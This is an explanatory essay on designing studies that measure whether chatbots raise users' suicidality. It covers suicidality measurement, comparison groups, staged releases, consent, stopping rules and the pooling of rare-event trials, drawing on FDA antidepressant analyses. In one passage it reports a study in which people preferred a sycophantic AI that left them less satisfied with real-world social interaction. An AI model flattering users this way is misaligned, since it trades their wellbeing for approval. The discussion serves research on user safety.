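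Two of the criticisms matter a lot for chatbots. First, the C-SSRS doesn't count the thought of being "better off dead" as suicidal ideation, but the depression questionnaire in the survey by Perlis, Gunning and colleagues has an item on it. A researcher who gave one of these to chatbot users and the other to non-users could find a difference even if both groups had the same thoughts. Second, the FDA's categories don't record how long the thoughts last. A chatbot that keeps someone dwelling on suicide for four hours instead of ten minutes could do harm without changing that person's category, so a study should also ask how long the thoughts last.

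### Whether asking does harm

DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled 13 studies and found no significant harm from asking about suicide, though many people worry that the question could put the idea into someone's head. Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Blades and colleagues, found slightly less suicidal ideation after people took part in research on suicide. That doesn't prove the questions helped, because people who feel especially bad at the start of a study often improve anyway.

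In the best-known experiment, Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,342 high-school students in New York State to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of those who had answered these questions reported suicidal thoughts since the survey, compared with 3.9% of the others. The ratio is 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8, so this experiment alone can't exclude a moderate increase, though the pooled results are more reassuring.

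A chatbot study might ask about suicidal thoughts every week for months, more often than Gould's experiment did, so researchers should monitor whether people become more distressed after the questions. A small effect from the questions would probably be similar in both groups, so it wouldn't by itself make a chatbot look dangerous.

### Silence, privacy and the duty to respond

Even when researchers ask everyone, some people don't answer. Suppose the chatbot group and the comparison group each have 1,000 people, 50 of them suicidal. Suppose also that 80% of people reply, except for the suicidal people in the chatbot group, of whom only 40% reply. The researchers would find 40 suicidal people among 800 replies in the comparison group (5.0%) and 20 among 780 in the chatbot group (2.6%). The chatbot would appear to nearly halve the risk, although the overall response rates are almost the same,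 at 80% and 78%.

Researchers should therefore do more than report that response rates were similar. They should pursue missing answers equally hard in both groups and make a special effort to reach a random sample of the people who still don't reply. They should also calculate how the result would change if people who never answered were more likely to be suicidal than those who did.

People may deny suicidal thoughts if they expect the chatbot's developer, an employer or a parent to see their answers. An independent team should hold the answers and keep them separate from users' accounts. It should tell participants beforehand which answers would lead someone to contact them, and when it would have to involve anyone else. Promising complete confidentiality would be dishonest, because researchers must act on an answer that suggests someone is in immediate danger.

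The FDA's first reason for asking is to make sure that suicidal patients get proper treatment. The agency cited two recent analyses in response to the objection that the questions help only to assess drugs, not the patients in the trial. In both, the severity of suicidal ideation at the start predicted suicidal behaviour over a fairly short follow-up. A study that asks thousands of people at home therefore needs trained staff who can respond quickly at any hour.

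This care can make a harmful product look safer than it is. Wilkinson (2026), in *Rapid Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, points out that hospital care, monitoring and emergency treatment make it harder to detect an intervention's effect in suicidality trials. Suppose a chatbot would double the number of suicide attempts from 20 to 40 per thousand users, and prompt help prevents half of the attempts in both groups. The ratio of 20 to 10 is still 2, but with 1,000 people in each group its confidence interval now includes 1. Researchers can't withhold help to get a clearer result, but they can recruit more people, give both groups the same help, and record each positive answer before anyone responds to it, so that ideation is counted even if the care then relieves it.

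The kind of help offered also affects who answers honestly. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, participants ranked possible chatbot replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. The researchers scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. If participants expect an emergency call whenever they report suicidal thoughts, those most at risk may be the most likely to deny them.

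A study could reserve emergency calls for immediate danger and otherwise offer participants a conversation with a clinician or help contacting someone they trust. In the same survey, people whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). The survey did not detect an association between suggestions of professional or crisis support and contacting a professional. These are only correlations, and people with supportive friends may be more likely both to get the suggestion and to follow it.

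## Choosing what to compare the chatbot with

Even if researchers ask everyone the same questions, the answers mean little without a suitable comparison group. In the antidepressant trials, the placebo group showed how many equally depressed people would have become suicidal without the drug. Both groups went to the same clinics on the same schedule. Neither was supposed to know which tablet they were taking, so they had similar hopes and fears about it.

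Nothing does all of this for a chatbot, though one trial came fairly close. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 160 adults to one of two versions of Woebot, a therapy chatbot: one used generative AI and the other followed fixed rules. Nobody told the participants which version they had. At the end, 66% of the generative group identified their version correctly, compared with 34% of the other group. If everyone had to choose one of the two versions, about 66% of *both* groups guessed "generative", so people couldn't tell the versions apart. In that case, the 66% figure doesn't show that blinding failed in the generative group.

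Blinding can therefore work when both groups get a chatbot. But if both versions raised the risk of suicidality equally, this trial would have found no difference.

### Four comparisons, four questions

Suppose 24 in every 1,000 users of a new model become suicidal over three months. The other rates in this table are also invented.

| What the new model is compared with | Suicidal per 1,000 in that group | Risk ratio for the new model | Question answered |
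|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 20 | 1.2 | Does using it raise the risk? |
| The previous model | 30 | 0.8 | Is the update safer? |
| A helpline | 16 | 1.5 | Would other help be better? |
| The new model without a safeguard | 26 | 0.92 | Does the safeguard work? |

All four ratios are correct, so the developer could truthfully announce that the update cut the risk by a fifth, while a regulator found that using the chatbot raised it by a fifth.

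People in a "no chatbot" comparison group will still search the web, talk to friends and perhaps open a rival chatbot, so researchers need to record what they do instead.

The right comparison depends on what other help people can realistically get. The consumer group Public Citizen has asked the FDA to require at least two randomised trials of any psychotherapy chatbot, which might compare it with therapists or drugs, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026). Such trials are a sensible test for a product sold as therapy, but someone who can't get a therapist needs to know whether the chatbot is better than no help.

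These comparisons can also leave out the kind of chatbot use that people worry about. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a randomised trial in young adults, limited chatbot use to scheduled sessions. This made the comparison with human therapists fairer, but it excluded unscheduled conversations, such as those in the middle of the night.

Comparing a safeguard with no safeguard can be ethical when we don't know whether the safeguard helps. For example, some chatbots end the conversation when suicide comes up. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that endings imposed on psychotherapy patients are associated with worse outcomes. They don't claim this proves that chatbot cut-offs are harmful, and they propose supervised experiments to compare policies.

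### Randomised trials of individuals

Random assignment deals with confounding by indication, but it doesn't guarantee that people follow their assignment, stay in the study or resemble ordinary users.

In the trial of Therabot, a chatbot built to deliver therapy, 106 adults used it for four weeks while 104 stayed on a waiting list. All had clinical-level symptoms, and the researchers followed them for another four weeks, according to Perlis's lecture slides, *AI and Mental Health*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a review for family doctors, reports that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the Therabot group.

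A waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are missing out, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the chatbot soon. Both could make Therabot look better than it is. The trial's conditions were also unusual. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team says that the researchers logged inappropriate or harmful replies, and that staff should review conversations closely during trials. Nobody monitors a teenager's conversations this way when they use a general-purpose chatbot alone. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* also used a waiting list, comparing the chatbot Wysa with ordinary waiting for NHS talking therapy over 12 weeks.

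OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a trial of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

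*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of a wellbeing app in which loneliness fell in both the app group and the control group, but faster in the app group. Without the control group, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the app.

The ChatGPT trial has two other weaknesses. It enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only the 981 who completed it. One reason for exclusion was missing the daily task three days in a row, which a person who became suicidal and went into hospital would probably do. The researchers also adjusted their comparisons for time spent chatting, even though the engaging voice led people to chat for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the balance that random assignment created.

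*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to ten minutes a day of either Replika, a companion chatbot, or word games as a control. After 21 days, there was no significant overall difference in social health between the groups. Because the games took the same time and came with the same surveys, they are closer to a placebo than a waiting list is, although participants knew which activity they had been assigned.

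The most careful comparison of model versions is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted one model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions left people six points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended, but emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between warm and cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

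Kirk and colleagues also turned on the model's memory of earlier conversations for half of the participants and turned it off for the rest. The memory setting had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A trial could test a safeguard in the same way.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for new ChatGPT messages sent from any device. Relative to the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The study found no significant effect on emotional state.

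Of these trials, this one comes closest to comparing ordinary ChatGPT use with no use, but it excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. That probably removed many of the people most attached to AI. The trial also measures the effect of stopping on existing users, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
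| Therabot | 210 | 4 weeks | Waiting list | Depression and anxiety |
| Campellone and colleagues | 160 | 2 weeks | Generative or rules-based Woebot | Satisfaction, bond with the chatbot, safety |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 enrolled, 981 analysed | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | Social health, loneliness, treating the chatbot as human |
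| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warmer or colder model | Appeal, attachment, emotional and social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | Loneliness, emotional state, wellbeing |

None of these trials had suicidality as a main outcome, and many trials don't record harm systematically. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a systematic review in which only two trials explicitly monitored adverse events, though it adds that newer studies have begun to do better. Campellone and colleagues monitored adverse events and found no serious ones. But 81 people used the generative version, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, which is about the rate of suicidal events among young patients on antidepressants.

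Better average symptoms don't rule out harm either. A pooled analysis of 18 chatbot trials with 3,477 participants, cited in the review for family doctors, found modest improvements in depression and anxiety that had disappeared by the three-month follow-up. Antidepressants also reduce depression on average, but they still made some young people suicidal.

### Encouraging people to use it less

Researchers can't assign millions of people to use or avoid a chatbot, but they can encourage a randomly chosen group to change how much they use it, for example by reminding them to take a break. They then compare everyone who got the reminder, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't get it.

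Suppose that a developer sends the reminder to 50,000 users and not to another 50,000. In the reminded group, 20% have long late-night sessions and 1.0% report suicidal thoughts. In the other group, the figures are 30% and 1.1%. Dividing the difference in suicidal thoughts by the difference in late-night use gives the effect on the people who changed their habits:

0.1 percentage points ÷ 0.10 = 1 percentage point

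So among people who stopped late-night sessions because of the reminder, one fewer in 100 had suicidal thoughts. But even with 100,000 people, the original difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The calculation assumes that the reminder affects suicidal thoughts only by reducing late-night use, and that it doesn't provoke anyone into using the chatbot more. A reminder that says "we care about you" could violate the first assumption by cheering people up directly. Zhao and colleagues paid people $80 for staying off AI for two weeks and $5.71 for staying off it for a day, and those payments might also have affected mood directly. An encouragement trial can't measure the effect of late-night use on people who ignore the encouragement, who may include the users most at risk.

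### Releasing a model in stages

Developers often release a new model to some users before others. If they choose the first group at random, they have a randomized trial until the rest get the model. Such a trial takes little extra effort and includes people who would never volunteer for a study.

Most staged releases aren't random. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied one at Change.org, where users in the United States, Britain and Canada got an AI writing tool 11 weeks before Australians did. The researchers assumed that, without the tool, petitions would have followed similar trends in all four countries. That assumption may be reasonable for petitions, but it would be risky for suicidality, because the 11 weeks ran from October to December, when the northern countries were heading into winter and Australia into summer. Assigning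 individual accounts at random would avoid this problem.

The Change.org researchers compared everyone who had access to the tool, whether or not they used it, with people who didn't have access. A chatbot study should do the same. The first people to try a new model choose to do so, so comparing them with everyone else would bring back the bias that random assignment removes.

A staged release is an imperfect comparison because some people have two accounts, and others dislike the version they get and switch to a rival. The comparison also ends when everyone has the new model, so an 11-week delay can't reveal harm that takes six months to develop. A developer could keep a small random group on the old model for longer, if that model is safe enough to keep running.

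### Comparing people with themselves

Another approach is to follow the same people over time. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a difficult childhood or a family history of suicide, but not of things that change.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". It compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum, then compared this change with the change in similar people who didn't use Replika. Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal ideation increased among the Replika users.

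This is worrying, but Replika may not be the cause. Someone whose marriage ends in March might download Replika in April and write about despair in May. Matching people on their earlier posts can't account for a divorce that happened after those posts. The date of a first post is also a poor estimate of when someone began using the app.

Researchers could instead compare a person's weeks of heavy and light use, but a bad week could lead to both more chatting and more suicidal thoughts. Checking which increased first would help. If suicidal thoughts usually increase before the chatting does, the chatting probably didn't trigger them. Developers have the usage data for this. OpenAI has already followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months to see how their use changed, as described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

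Studies that follow people over time without a comparison group tend to make a product look good. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot made by Slingshot AI to 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Their depression fell a great deal within ten weeks, but many of them would probably have felt better by then without the chatbot.

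### When a chatbot disappears

Sometimes a company or government changes access to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to any one user's mental health. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which some users regarded as a companion, with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. After an outcry, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

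*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It found that suicidal expression in the platforms' Reddit forums increased as soon as a disruption began, along with anxiety, stress and grief. Suicidal expression increased more when the disruption removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

These results probably overstate the typical effect. Except when users lost access completely, Do and colleagues included an event only if a negative reaction was documented, so they left out changes that nobody minded. The mix of people posting in a forum also changes on the day a companion disappears, because contented users have little reason to write.

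The results are also about losing a chatbot rather than using one. If suicidal expression increases after a model disappears, the model may have been protecting people or may have made them dependent on it. Similarly, we can't tell from symptoms after stopping an antidepressant whether the patient should have started it.

Hospital records would be better evidence than forum posts. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, from 31 March to 28 April 2023, shows how a study using them might work. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. Researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm in the same way, but they would be unlikely to detect much, because ChatGPT was only four months old and any effect on its users would be hard to see in national figures.

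Character.AI's age limit is more promising, because people just under 18 are very similar to people just over 18. A researcher could check whether the two groups' hospital visits diverged after November 2025, though some teenagers will have lied about their age. Outages are closer to random than either of these, since users can't predict them. But an outage of a few hours can show only immediate effects, not how months of use affect sleep or friendships.

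### When to count an event

The FDA's exposure window closed one day after blinded treatment ended. This worked because trial staff knew when each patient had stopped taking the tablets. But a chatbot user who stops logging in may be well, in hospital or dead.

Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot, 1,000 don't, and 20 in each group have a suicidal event. Eight of the chatbot users have theirs after they last log in. A researcher who relies on the chatbot's records for users and phone calls for non-users will count 12 events among users and 20 among non-users. The chatbot will appear to reduce the risk by 40%, although it has no effect.

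The main analysis should therefore count every event from the day of random assignment until a fixed date, including events among people who quit or never started. Researchers can then look separately at events during use, within a day of the last session and within a month of it. An excess during use would suggest that something in the conversations caused it, while a later excess would fit a slower process such as losing touch with friends. In a trial where people give up a chatbot, counting must begin on the first day without it, since distress may peak then.

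Researchers also shouldn't define users by how long they use the chatbot. A group of "people who used it for at least 30 days" excludes anyone who died in the second week.

A company may learn little from its own platform, as Woebot shows. Alison Darcy of Woebot Health writes in the American Academy's publication that more than 1.5 million people used the chatbot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. If 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year regardless of the chatbot, we would expect about 12 deaths in a single month. The company relied on users' reports, follow-up surveys and reviews of flagged conversations, which are unlikely to reveal the death of someone who stops writing.

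Surveys lose people as well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, and only 439 answered again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so a study based on log-ins would have missed them. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 743 who didn't answer, but no adjustment can show whether any of them had died. Losses can also differ between groups. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 14% of those who gave up AI for two weeks didn't complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the others.

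When people join a study, researchers should ask them for a second contact, such as a relative, and for permission to check hospital and death records. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose a similar system in which people donate their chatbot transcripts and researchers link these to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They want identifiers stored separately and access strictly limited, because the combined data would be extremely sensitive.

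### Consent, people at risk and when to stop

Participants need to know that the chatbot might make them feel worse and that researchers will ask about suicide. They must also be able to leave the study without losing access to help.

Deciding whether to include people who are already suicidal is harder. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. This protects people at high risk from an unproven product, but the results may not apply to them, even though they use chatbots outside trials.

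I think whether a trial is justified should depend on what it changes. If someone has recently attempted suicide and doesn't use a chatbot, it would be hard to justify giving them one suspected of causing harm. It is much easier to justify inviting someone who already uses a chatbot to try a version that may be safer, with a clinician available. Both groups would need the same crisis support.

An independent board should see each group's results while the trial is running, so the researchers can stay blinded. A paid outside doctor chaired Woebot's safety committee, but the other two members were company executives. For a trial that could affect lawsuits against the developer, every member should come from outside the company. Darcy warns that expensive oversight can tempt companies to behave as if they were unregulated, which is a reason for regulators or funders to share the cost.

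The board also needs rules, written in advance, for stopping the trial. Campellone and colleagues planned to consider stopping if a serious safety event was related to the conduct of the study. That works for a two-week trial of 160 people, but in a trial of 100,000, some people will probably attempt suicide whatever the chatbot does, so the board has to compare the groups. If it compares them five times and treats any result that is significant at the usual 5% level as proof of harm, a harmless chatbot has about a 14% chance of causing a false alarm. The board should require stronger evidence at each comparison to keep the overall risk of a false alarm low. Many people would accept a somewhat higher risk when testing for harm, because continuing the trial could lead to deaths.

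### Testing on ordinary users

A developer could run such a trial on its ordinary users during a release, without asking each of them. The best argument for doing so is that every release is already a badly designed experiment. If a company is about to give everyone a new model, choosing at random who gets it first exposes nobody to a model they wouldn't have received anyway. If the model turns out to be harmful, half the users will have avoided it for a while.

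Developers already use people's reactions to shape their models, but mostly to learn what people like. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most people preferred a sycophantic AI when they had a choice of styles. But after three weeks of using one, people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A developer that tests only for preference could easily choose the more harmful model.

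The case against comparing versions on users without telling them is that they can't refuse or leave, and some are children. If researchers suspect that one version makes people suicidal, watching to see whether it does is very different from testing the colour of a button. The developer would also hold all the data and might not publish a bad result.

Skipping consent also has a practical drawback, because researchers then can't properly ask people about suicidal thoughts or check their hospital records. They would have only the chat logs, in which a model looks more dangerous if people confide in it more.

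A reasonable compromise is to randomise the order of release for everyone, but only between versions the developer would be willing to give to anybody. The developer should announce this publicly and let people opt out. An independent team would invite a random sample of users to consent to a study that includes regular questions, crisis support and researchers' access to their health records. The invitations should go out before anyone gets the new model, because a model that makes people more trusting could also make them more likely to agree to take part.

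## How many people a study needs, and how to pool small ones

We can learn almost nothing from a trial in which too few people become suicidal, even if it has a sensible comparison group and everyone answers honestly. If 4 out of 100 people have a suicidal event in one group and 2 out of 100 in the other, the difference could easily be luck. If the counts are 4,000 and 2,000 in groups of 100,000, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

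### The calculation

Researchers can work out beforehand roughly how many people they need. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₀ is the share of the comparison group expected to have an event, and p₁ is the share of the exposed group. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results would vary by chance. z₁ sets how strict the test is. At 1.96, a product with no effect would produce a "significant" difference, in either direction, in 5% of trials. z₂ sets the statistical power, which is the chance that the study will detect an effect of the assumed size if it exists. At 0.84 the power is 80%, so a trial would miss an effect of that size one time in five.

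For rates of 2% and 4%, the square brackets come to 0.058. Dividing by 0.02² gives 145, and multiplying by 7.85, the square of 1.96 + 0.84, gives about 1,140 people per group. The other rows in this table use the same method:

| Outcome | Comparison group | Exposed group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal event during a short trial | 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| Signs of planning or intent in a week's chats | 0.15% | 0.30% | 15,700 |
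| Signs of planning or intent in a week's chats | 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 |
| Death by suicide within eight weeks | 2.2 per 100,000 | 4.3 per 100,000 | 1.1 million |
| Death by suicide within eight weeks | 2.2 per 100,000 | 2.6 per 100,000 | 20 million |

The last two rows assume 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly the US rate. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) puts suicides worldwide at more than 720,000 a year, or about 9 per 100,000. At that rate, detecting a doubling would take about 1.7 million people per group.

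These studies need to be so large because they look for small effects. Detecting a 20% increase takes about 18 times as many people as detecting a doubling.

The table also assumes that researchers measure the outcome perfectly. With the classifier from the earlier example, which has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, true rates of 0.15% and 0.30% would be measured as 0.63% and 0.77%. The study would then need about 61,000 people per group instead of 15,700. Small differences between groups also require large studies. In the example of reminders to take a break, 1.0% of one group and 1.1% of the other reported suicidal thoughts. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 163,000 people per group, not the 50,000 in the example.

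A study can be smaller if it enrolls people at higher risk. If 5% of the comparison group would have an event, the study needs about 8,200 people per group to detect a rise of a fifth, to 6%. But the result may not apply to people at lower risk, and such a study needs much more careful supervision.

### When nobody has an event

Small chatbot trials, such as the one by Campellone and colleagues, often report no serious events, but the true risk may still be above zero. If each person's risk is p, the chance that none of the n people in a study has an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so risks higher than this are hard to reconcile with a count of zero. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications,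 and say it works for groups of more than 30.

If 300 people use a chatbot and none of them attempts suicide, the true risk could still be as high as 1%. This upper limit applies only to the group that used the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the risk would have been lower without it.

### Users, not messages

The formula assumes that each observation is independent. Two messages that someone writes on the same bad night are related, so 50 messages from each of 1,000 users can't be counted as 50,000 independent observations.

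Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per person and ρ is how strongly one person's messages resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 15.7, and the 50,000 messages give about as much information as 3,200 independent ones. A researcher who ignored this would report a confidence interval a quarter as wide as it should be. Counting conversations has the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues ask how many conversations a year include a bad chatbot response to someone seeking support, so one person who has a terrible month could supply dozens.

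Counting each person once is simpler. Researchers assign people, not messages, to one chatbot or another, and a regulator wants to know how many more people become suicidal.

### Twenty-four small trials

The FDA's pooled analysis of antidepressants in children and adolescents, which Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin published in 2006, included 24 trials with 4,582 patients. That is about 190 patients per trial, or 95 per group if split evenly. By the formula, a trial of that size had roughly a one in eight chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

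Unsurprisingly, then, only TADS, the publicly funded trial, was significant by itself, with a risk ratio of 4.62 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 20.92). Anyone who read the other 23 trials one at a time would have found no significant difference in any of them. Reading TADS alone would also have been misleading, because a small trial reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large.

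Together, the trials gave a risk ratio of 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98). In a 2026 exchange in the policy magazine Regulation, Khan and colleagues called the evidence behind the warning "mixed and inconclusive". Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, who had all worked on the question at the FDA, replied, correctly, that the pooled result is statistically significant by any standard definition. The individual trials do look mixed, but trials this small would look mixed even if the drugs doubled the risk in every one.

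Nobody died by suicide in the 24 trials. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a risk of up to 65 deaths per 100,000 patients over a short trial, about 30 times the risk in the general US population over eight weeks. The trials therefore provide good evidence about suicidal thoughts and behaviour but almost none about deaths.

### How pooling works

The obvious way to combine trials is to add up all the patients, but this can create an effect where there is none. Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that two trials tested it:

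| | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Risk in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, severely ill patients | 18 of 300 | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Trial B, mildly ill patients | 1 of 100 | 3 of 300 | 1% |
| Simple total | 19 of 400 | 9 of 400 | 4.8% and 2.3% |

In the totals, the drug appears to double the risk only because most of the people who took it were in the trial of severely ill patients.

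The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids the problem by comparing drug with placebo inside each trial before combining the results. For each trial, it multiplies the events on the drug by the number of people on placebo and divides by the trial's total number of people. This gives 18 × 100 ÷ 400 = 4.5 for trial A and 1 × 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75 for trial B, which add up to 5.25. It then multiplies the events on placebo by the number of people on the drug and divides by the same total. This gives 6 × 300 ÷ 400 = 4.5 and 3 × 100 ÷ 400 = 0.75, which also add up to 5.25. The pooled risk ratio is the first sum divided by the second, 5.25 ÷ 5.25 = 1, which is correct.

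A trial with no events in either group adds zero to both sums, so it drops out of the risk ratio, as four of the FDA's 24 trials did. This is reasonable because a trial in which nobody became suicidal can't show which group was at higher risk. But it does show that events were rare, so it belongs in any estimate of the absolute risk.

Some analysts include trials in which nobody had an event by adding half an event to each group. This biases the result when the groups differ in size. If 1,000 people took a drug, 500 took a placebo and nobody had an event, adding half an event to each group makes the drug appear to halve the risk.

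Analysts must also decide whether to treat all the trials as sharing one true effect. A fixed-effect model assumes that they do, and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, and estimates the average. Suppose a large trial has a risk ratio of 1.2 (0.99 to 1.46) and a small one has 3.0 (1.4 to 6.6). A fixed-effect model gives 1.27 (1.05 to 1.53), because the large trial gets nearly all the weight. A standard random-effects model gives 1.75 (0.72 to 4.2). It uses the disagreement between the trials to estimate how much the effect varies, which here gives the small trial much more weight and makes the interval much wider.

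Both answers are valid, but they address different questions, so reporting only the more convenient one would be misleading. For the paediatric trials, there was reason to expect real variation, because nobody could explain why the results differed between drugs and trials. But 89 cases across 20 trials are too few to show how much of the difference was due to chance.

A single trial can also dominate a pooled result. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* (Hawkins, Coryell and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of 29 longer trials with 6,934 patients. Suicide attempts were nine times as common on antidepressants, but one trial supplied most of the events, and the difference disappeared without it. Anyone who pools rare events should repeat the analysis, leaving out each trial in turn.

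### Which absolute difference?

The FDA's risk ratio is easier to determine than the number of extra cases. Of the 4,582 patients, 89 (1.9%) had the main outcome, definite suicidal ideation or behaviour. If the drug and placebo groups were about equal in size, a risk ratio of 1.95 implies that about 2.6% of patients on the drug and 1.3% on placebo had this outcome, or about 1.3 extra cases per 100 patients given the drug.

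When the unclear events were included, 120 patients had an event. If antidepressants doubled the risk of this broader outcome too, the rates would be about 3.5% on the drugs and 1.7% on placebo. These are close to the 4% and 2% that Laughren reported, so the two extra cases per hundred patients in that report probably refer to the broader outcome.

Hawkins and colleagues cite another analysis from around the same time that included more trials and found only 0.7 extra cases per 100 (0.1 to 1.3), or one extra suicidal young person for every 143 treated. It also estimated that one patient benefited for every eight treated. All of these figures are compatible with the drugs roughly doubling the risk, but a parent might reasonably feel differently about a risk of one in 50 than about one in 143.

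### An average that hid two opposite effects

After the paediatric result, the FDA asked eight companies for their adult trials. Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009), in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, pooled 372 of them, with 99,231 participants. Suicidal ideation or behaviour occurred in 326 of 63,327 people on an antidepressant and 204 of 35,904 on placebo. The odds ratio was 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02), which suggests the drugs made little difference or helped slightly.

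About a fifth of the participants were taking the drugs for something other than a psychiatric disorder, and very few of them became suicidal. The researchers left these people out of the analysis by age, which covers 295 trials and 77,207 participants:

| Age | Share of participants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Change in cases per 1,000 people on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 10% | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 5.3 more |
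| 25 to 64 | 82% | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 1.5 fewer |
| 65 and over | 8% | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 6.3 fewer |
| All ages | 100% | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) | 1.3 fewer |

The average looks reassuring because so few of the participants were young. If half of them had been under 25, with the same effect at each age, the average would have been about 1.7 *more* cases per 1,000. Stone and colleagues make the same point, and warn that the overall figure doesn't generalise to other populations. A chatbot's average effect also depends on who uses it. Two companies with equally risky products could report different results, one finding no effect and the other a harmful effect, just because the second has more teenage users.

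If a study splits its results into enough age groups, one will look harmed by chance. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Stone and colleagues therefore fixed the order of their tests in advance. They first tested for an increase among all adults. After ruling that out, they tested the under-25s, the adults closest in age to the children in the earlier trials. They would have tested people aged 25 to 34 only if the under-25s had shown an increase, and the same rule applied to each older group.

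This stopped them from searching the age groups for a bad result. But it was less strict than testing only one hypothesis, because a harmless drug still had two chances to look harmful, first in everyone and then in young people. They also ran the sequence for two outcomes in parallel.

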